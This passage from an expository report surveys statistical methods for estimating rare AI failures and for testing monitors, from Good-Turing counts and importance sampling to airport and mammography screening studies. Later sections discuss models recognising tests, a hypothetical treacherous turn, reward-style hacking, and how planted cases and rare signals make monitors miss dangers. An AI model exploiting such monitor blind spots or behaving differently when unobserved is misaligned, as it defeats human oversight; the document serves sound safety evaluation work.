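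Ecologists use similar counts to estimate how many species they have missed. If six kinds of failure appeared exactly twice, a common formula gives at least 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 undiscovered kinds, and predicts that another 2,000 attempts will reveal about eight of them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes such extrapolations for software. A red team can test the forecast with a second round of attempts.

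The computer scientist Marcel Böhme brought these methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether the software crashes. If nothing has crashed, no kind of crash has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too reassuring. (The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% after 2,000 attempts without a failure.) Böhme's *STADS* (2018) therefore counts the different paths that inputs take through the software. If every new vulnerability also involves a new path, the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new vulnerability.

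The formal guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate is weak for small risks, although *Assurances in Software Testing* describes the estimate as accurate however common or rare the different species are. Under the version of the guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a team with 2,000 attempts can be 95% sure only that its estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the truth, which is useless for an estimate of 0.6%. Getting within 0.6 points would take about 700,000 attempts. This guarantee covers the worst case, and the error is usually much smaller.

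Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, tested the estimate on artificial data because real bug archives usually don't record how many users encountered each bug. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 user reports. The estimated chance of encountering an undiscovered bug averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of runs, so a developer can't treat a single estimate as an upper limit.

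The method assumes that the attempts are independent and come from the same source. Red-teamers break this assumption if they copy each other's ideas, because the same failures then recur, few kinds appear only once, and the estimate is too low. They also break it by deliberately avoiding failures they already know about, which makes the estimate too high because nearly every kind appears only once. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts failures into kinds. If the team merged its twelve single failures into three broader kinds with four failures each, the estimate would fall from 0.6% to zero, so the team should decide what counts as a kind before it starts.

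The 0.6% also applies only to the next attempt by the same testers, who may behave quite differently from users. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas avoid this problem by using reports from users, so each bug counts in proportion to how many people encounter it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to situations that testers have covered too few times or not at all. This is useful because one safe response in an unusual situation is poor evidence that the next will be safe.

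### Two teams with separate lists

Suppose one team finds 30 failures and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the failures, there are 30/0.6 = 50 altogether. The teams have found 38 between them, so 12 remain undiscovered. Biologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes the same calculation for two groups of experts who independently test software for security.

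A third team can test the estimate of 12 undiscovered failures. If that team typically finds half of all failures, it should find about six new ones. If it finds 20 new ones, the estimate was too low. The estimate is rough even when its assumptions hold, because the first two teams could easily have had 10 failures in common by chance, which would have raised the estimated total to 60, with 20 undiscovered.

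The main assumption is that a failure found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Teams that read the same papers and use the same tools will violate this assumption because they tend to find and miss the same failures. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimated total number of failures too small.

Teams can make this mistake without speaking to each other if some failures are easier to find than others. Imagine a model with 30 easy failures, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 70 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. Two independent teams will find about 27 or 28 failures each, with about 19 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 39, of which the teams have found about 36. They would report three or four undiscovered failures when there are about 64.

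If the teams divide the work, so that one tests medical advice and the other tests computer security, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method also requires counts of the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. A red team that keeps a single shared list loses these counts.

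Even a correct count doesn't measure how much harm remains. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten bugs in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Capture-recapture estimates how many bugs there are, while Good–Turing estimates how often someone will meet a new one.

### From 900 queries to 90,000

Both methods count failures, so they need some to have occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses queries that haven't produced a failure yet. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that got a safe answer may have a small chance of getting a harmful one next time. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they forecast its highest value in a much larger set of queries.

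They first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, then suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with scores above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend it to estimate the score that one query in n should exceed.

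On this line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, it falls to 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, or chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A team that had seen only safe answers could therefore expect harmful ones after release.

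To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they measured how likely the tested model was to give one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

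Across all the sizes tested in the main experiment, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a huge proportional error made no practical difference. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

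The researchers also tried a more realistic measure, sampling many answers to each query and checking whether any contained useful information. On this measure, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query would succeed more often than not. In both experiments, the larger set contained the same kind of queries as the small test and was at most a thousand times as large.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real conversations. They took chatbot users' messages that a filter had marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

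Random variation in the highest scores tends to make forecasts slightly too high, and a curved tail can push them either way. But forecasts are too low when the small test misses a rare, especially risky kind of query, because a line through the scores of ordinary queries provides no information about that kind. If one query in 5,000 is of that kind, a test of 900 queries has an 84% chance of containing none, while a set of 90,000 will contain about 18.

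As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its worst failures fit the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 and lowered the worst risk. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, because a model may learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure.

### Probabilities too small to sample

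Researchers can also estimate the probability of a rare failure directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave random text to very small language models and estimated how often a particular word or word fragment would come next. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

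The methods that did best used importance sampling. Suppose a failure occurs for one input in a million. A researcher draws inputs from an altered mixture in which the failure occurs for one in 1,000, and counts each one she sees as a thousandth of a failure. In 100,000 draws she should see about 100 failures, which count as 0.1. Her estimate of the original failure rate is then 0.1/100,000, or one in a million.

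Importance sampling works only if the red-teamer can find inputs that cause the failure. If she finds none, the estimate is zero, however likely such inputs are to exist. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal calculations, without searching for failures. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. They have not shown that either approach works for long answers or for plans that an AI system carries out over many steps.

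They scored an estimate q of a true probability p with

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4, whether the truth is 1% or one in a billion. This avoids the Brier score's indifference to errors in small probabilities. But the penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the tester has to know p.

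*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a family of proper scores that stay finite at zero and let the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The paper's own method scored better overall when the two errors were penalized about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalized much more. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method.

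Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to larger models and complete answers. They tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. The researchers then sampled from a version of the model they had altered to misbehave more often, and corrected for the alteration. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

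Ordinary rewording of a request could greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance that Llama would answer harmfully from about one in 8 million to 28%. A red-teamer who tests only one wording may therefore learn very little about the request's risk.

Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups, which made the test much easier than predicting the answers to requests on new subjects. Their smallest estimates also can't be checked in practice, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm a probability of five in a trillion.

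*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model will give an extremely long or repetitive answer, using only the model's responses. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the estimates varied substantially when that distribution changed. The paper therefore presents the estimates as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates that users would experience.

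### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams and colleagues did forecast what users would experience. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response, and had the new model write another. They used the share of these new responses that contained each kind of misbehaviour as their forecast. After release, they measured the share in the model's actual responses to users in the same way. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

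| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Over three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, where the actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000 was 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues think this error arose mostly because they generated the simulated responses under different conditions from the real ones. They suspect that such mismatches came mainly from using different software to produce the responses, which they have since fixed.

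On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were closer in 11 of 20 categories. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but selecting those categories brings back the forecaster's dilemma, since it makes any forecast of no change look bad.

Another weakness of the check is that the same language model graded both the simulated and the real responses. Any harm it missed would be absent from both sets of grades, so the forecast would still look accurate. People outside the company can repeat the exercise with public data. When Williams and colleagues did this with conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data.

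### Scoring the red-teamer's own ratings

All of these results come from scoring a statistical procedure. Red-teamers also make personal judgments, such as "users will hardly ever run into this" or "this failure is critical", and a developer may rely on them when deciding what to repair. A red-teamer could easily turn the first kind into a forecast by stating, for each failure, the probability that users will run into it more than 100 times in the month after release. The developer could then count how often users did.

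One example from computer security is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which gives each publicly listed software vulnerability a probability that attackers will use it within the next 30 days. If 10,000 vulnerabilities have a forecast of 1%, attackers should use about 100 of them, which is enough to detect a large error. The outcome data are incomplete because nobody sees every attack. A single red team will have far fewer findings, so AI developers would have to pool their findings to test forecasts near 1%.

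A severity rating such as "critical" is harder to score because no later event shows that it was right. Testers can compare raters with each other, but the raw agreement rate is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two people rate 200 failures, each calls ten of them critical, and only two failures are on both lists. They agree on 184 of the 200, or 92%, but two people who each picked ten at random would agree on about 90.5%, so 92% is barely better than chance. Even perfect agreement could mean only that both raters learned the same mistakes from the same training.

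### When users adapt or the model changes

Every estimate in this section assumes that future inputs will resemble those in the test. This is often roughly true of an assistant that millions of people use for the same tasks every week, and the forecasts for ChatGPT were useful in that setting. It is much less true when people are trying to cause harm. A failure that one user in ten million would find by chance can become common within a day if she tells others how to produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* did not study attackers who adapt in this way. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of inputs can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

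Repairs create a similar problem. Suppose 5% of users hit a known bug that stops them from signing in, and another bug lies behind it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas correctly argue that the hidden bug can't affect more users than the first, but once the developer fixes the first, up to 5% of users may meet the second, even if the Good–Turing estimate for the old version was 0.6%. Retraining a model after red-teaming likewise changes the system that the estimate applied to.

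A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to tell tests from real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, and only 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones, but it takes many of them to reveal a rare failure. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

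Wu and Hilton discuss the hardest case, a treacherous turn by a model that looks for signs that it is no longer in training. They suggest testing the model on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation it could meet after release some small probability, and estimating how often it would do something catastrophic. Their present methods are far from able to do this. Importance sampling would need an input that convinces the model that its opportunity is real, and a model that is good at recognising tests might not be convinced by any input a tester can write.

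## How can a monitor be tested when real alarms almost never come?

The monitor in the first section caught 95% of dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones. If one case in 100,000 is dangerous, only about one in 1,050 of its alarms is real. Catching every dangerous case would barely change this, because in ten million cases it would raise the number of real alarms from 95 to 100, alongside about 100,000 false ones. To make half of the alarms real, the monitor would have to flag only one safe case in about 105,000.

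This may still be tolerable. If someone can check an alarm in a minute, finding one real danger takes about 18 hours of work. The false alarm rate is also easy to measure, because nearly every case is safe. The hit rate is much harder to measure, because estimating a rate of 95% to within five percentage points takes about 73 dangerous cases. Ordinary work would produce that many only over about 7.3 million cases, and someone would still have to identify them.

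### Planted cases at airports

Instead of waiting for real dangers, testers can plant artificial ones in the monitor's ordinary work. Many airports do this with threat image projection. Software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether the bag is safe. She gets feedback on the planted threats, and the airport records the share she finds. At many airports, European rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

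Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the fake threats that software inserted into X-ray images. They asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of these images were. About a third looked unrealistic, either because the software had placed the threat badly (inside the heel of a shoe, for example) or because no terrorist would hide a weapon there. Of the images with threats among loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with threats in bags.

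Screeners found 88% of the planted threats, but they would probably find a smaller share of real ones, because some of the planted threats were unrealistic and should be easier to find. If screeners found every unrealistic threat, they found about 82% of the others. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who find more planted threats also do better in a separate certification test.

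Planted images also cover only the weapons that somebody thought to record, and only the part of the job done at the screen. In a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, airport security failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. The test was done in another country under different conditions, so we can't attribute the whole gap between its result and scores on planted images to unrealistic images. But the result is a reason not to treat a score on planted images as the probability of stopping an attacker.

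### Correcting for prevalence

Some monitors state a probability for each case, and a tester can check whether these are calibrated on a batch that includes planted cases. The probabilities then apply to that batch, where danger is much more common than in real work. To convert them, she multiplies the odds:

real odds = test odds × (odds of danger in real work / odds of danger in the test)

Suppose half the cases in a test are planted dangerous ones, and the monitor gives a case a 90% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds of danger in the test were 1 to 1 to begin with, so the evidence in that case multiplied them by 9. In real work the odds of danger start at 1 to 99,999, so the same evidence raises them to only 9 to 99,999, a chance of about 0.009%.

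This correction works only if planted cases resemble real ones. The odds of 9 to 1 mean that such evidence appears nine times as often in planted cases as in safe ones, for example in 45% of planted cases and 5% of safe ones. If the evidence appears in only 15% of real dangerous cases, the right answer is 0.003%. The tester can't discover this from the test, because all the dangerous cases in it are planted. She also has to draw the safe cases from real work, or the 5% may be wrong too.

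Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, use a more general correction for monitors whose probabilities are not calibrated to begin with. If p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one, then

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

and they estimate α and β from cases with known answers. The correction for prevalence is the special case where α is 1 and β is the change in the log odds of danger, which is −11.5 in the example above.

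After such a correction, hardly any case will have an estimated risk above 50%, so a monitor that raises the alarm only above that level would miss almost every danger, even if it were perfectly calibrated. The threshold should depend on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a check costs $100 and a missed danger costs $100 million, every case with a risk above one in a million is worth checking, including a case with a risk of 0.009%, which is 90 times that threshold.

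### People miss what they seldom see

The calculations so far assume that a monitor's hit rate is the same whether danger is common or rare, but for people it usually isn't. The psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the miss rate rose fourfold when they reduced the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

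Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session.

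| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The miss rate at work is based on only 15 missed cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that no patient's health depended on the test session. Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made the radiologists less careful in the test. Seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed at work were found by all six radiologists in the test, so those seven were clearly visible to someone who expected to see cancer. A hospital that relied on the test session alone would have underestimated its miss rate by more than half.

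*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in this threshold, which suggests that publication bias exaggerates the average. Most of the studies used a prevalence between 2% and 5%.

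There is less evidence about much rarer targets, but it is worrying. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A danger that occurs once in 100,000 cases is 150 times rarer than 0.15%. Professionals may do better than people playing a game, although Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their thresholds shifted.

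The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

The players' results suggest a less obvious problem with planted cases. Players adjusted to how often each particular item appeared, not just to how often they saw anything illegal. If an airport plants many images of guns and ordinary bombs, its screeners may stay alert to those but not to a new type of bomb that remains ultra-rare. The recorded hit rate would then be accurate for the planted weapons and far too high for the new one.

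### Remedies and their price

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including having them search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were frequent and people received feedback. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes a similar result with airport screeners, whose improvement lasted after threats became rare again.

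The successful remedy also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if it makes people readier to raise an alarm but no better at telling dangers from harmless cases. If it raised a monitor's hit rate from 70% to 90% and its false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, then in ten million cases with 100 dangers it would catch 20 more dangers and add about 100,000 false alarms, or 5,000 for each extra danger caught. That could be worthwhile for detecting bombs but not for detecting shoplifting.

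Feedback can also make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Epping and colleagues tested a remedy with 290 people looking for cancerous cells on a medical labelling platform. The share of cancerous cells among those to be labelled stayed at 20%. When half the cells used for feedback were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

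Asking more people doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistake. Epping and colleagues re-analysed an earlier experiment in which students judged whether cells were cancerous, knowing that only 10% were. The average student missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss a danger than to find it, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

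A group's judgments can be useful if a tester corrects them. When people on the platform received the unbalanced feedback, groups that voted yes or no missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups that gave probabilities missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%, after Epping and colleagues used their formula to correct both the individual answers and the group averages. But the correction relied on 116 cancerous cells with known answers, and for most catastrophes nobody has even one real example.

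### Misses that nobody looks for

Suppose a monitor flags 95 real dangers among ten million cases, investigators confirm them, and nobody examines the unflagged cases. The record would look the same whether the monitor had missed five dangers or 5,000. This problem, called verification bias, arises when the monitor's verdict determines which cases people check. It happens at airports. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that the screener's decision determines whether a bag gets a second search.

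Some misses are discovered because they cause harm, but these are unlikely to be typical. The bias can also spread to a new monitor trained on the old records, because every danger the old monitor missed will count as a safe example.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the unflagged cases. The sample has to be very large because a good monitor misses very few dangers. The rule of three gives the number of audits needed if none of them finds a miss. The table is for a hypothetical monitor that has flagged 95 real dangers in ten million cases.

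| What the audit must show, with 95% confidence | Misses allowed in ten million cases | Audits needed without finding a miss | Chance that a monitor with a true hit rate of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It catches at least half of all dangers | 95 | 310,000 | 85% |
| It catches at least 90% | 11 | 2.8 million | 24% |
| It catches at least 95% | 5 | 5.9 million | 5% |

An audit of 310,000 cases is therefore enough to expose a monitor that misses most dangers, but most organisations cannot prove that a monitor is excellent. The table also assumes that auditors recognise every danger they see. If they missed 30%, as the radiologists did, they would need about 1.4 times as many cases. They may well miss more, because dangers are even rarer among unflagged cases. A tester can measure the auditors' miss rate by planting known dangers in the audit.

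Auditors can work more efficiently by checking suspicious cases more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures of language models. Suppose a monitor gives each case a suspicion score, and 80% of its misses are among the most suspicious 1% of unflagged cases. Auditors who checked only that 1% would find most of the misses with a hundredth of the work. But they would learn nothing about dangers with low suspicion scores, so they would still need a random sample of the rest. They also can't know in advance what share of the misses is in that 1%.

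### People who watch AI systems

People already monitor AI systems when they review code that an AI agent has written. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in such code. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden fault in two. Participants had been told that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

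Participants missed the hidden fault in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had found and fixed the fault, so it was almost useless for telling good reviews from bad ones. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

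A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

Hidden faults appeared in a third of these tasks. If the low-prevalence effect applies to code as it does to mammograms, reviewers who encounter one fault in thousands of tasks will miss an even larger share of faults. But professional programmers who know their own software may do better than these participants, most of whom described their skills as intermediate.

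### Models that watch AI systems

Developers also use language models as monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests them on labelled examples of misbehaviour, such as breaking safety rules or exploiting loopholes in a task, and reports a miss rate and a false alarm rate. Neither rate depends directly on how common misbehaviour is, so a developer can combine them with her own estimate of its prevalence, provided the examples resemble what her systems would do.

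It is unclear whether models have anything like the low-prevalence effect, in which people find signals harder to detect when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) borrows this idea from research on people, but cautions that lapses of human attention have no obvious analogue in a language model. A model that judges each case separately can't get used to a long run of harmless ones. It might still become less likely to flag a case if it is told that misbehaviour is rare, or if it reads many harmless cases together. A tester can check this by giving it the same dangerous cases in batches with different proportions of harmless ones.

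The shortage of real examples is a bigger problem. Testers can write artificial misbehaviour or ask a model to produce it, but a monitor may then learn to recognise the style of the examples, as screeners recognise a planted gun that is badly placed. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of planted cases and of the real dangers that resemble them, but only 20% of other real dangers. If half of real dangers resemble the planted cases, the monitor catches 57.5% of real dangers overall.

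*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a way to find real examples of misbehaviour without defining misbehaviour in advance. The method compares groups of AI agents, such as the same model on several benchmarks, and flags behaviour that is unusually common in one group for people to review. In one case study, adding examples found this way to weaker monitors' instructions improved their discrimination by up to 6.5 percentage points. Because the method relies on differences between groups, it could miss misbehaviour that is equally common in all of them. It also can't find misbehaviour that no system has shown yet.

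### When the watched system recognises the test

A gun in an X-ray image looks the same whether or not anyone is testing the screener, but an AI system may behave differently if it recognises a test. A monitor tested on that behaviour may fail to catch what the system does in real use.

Many models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. If we pick one record of each kind at random, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they try to do so unprompted or act on it.

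The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as usual. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the parts of a model's internal activity linked to recognising tests changed its safety-related behaviour. The error could also go in either direction, since a system may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

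For rare dangers, a gap of less than 1% is not reassuring. Suppose a system did something dangerous in 0.1% of real cases and never in tests. Such a study would not count a gap that small, but the danger would be 100 times as common as the one in 100,000 assumed above.

Testers can make their cases more realistic by building them from records of real use, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. This is hardest for the most serious risks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks, which AI systems probably don't yet perform in real use. A system that knew this could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the details. This clue will weaken as companies routinely give AI systems such tasks, but by then the systems will also be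 able to cause real harm.
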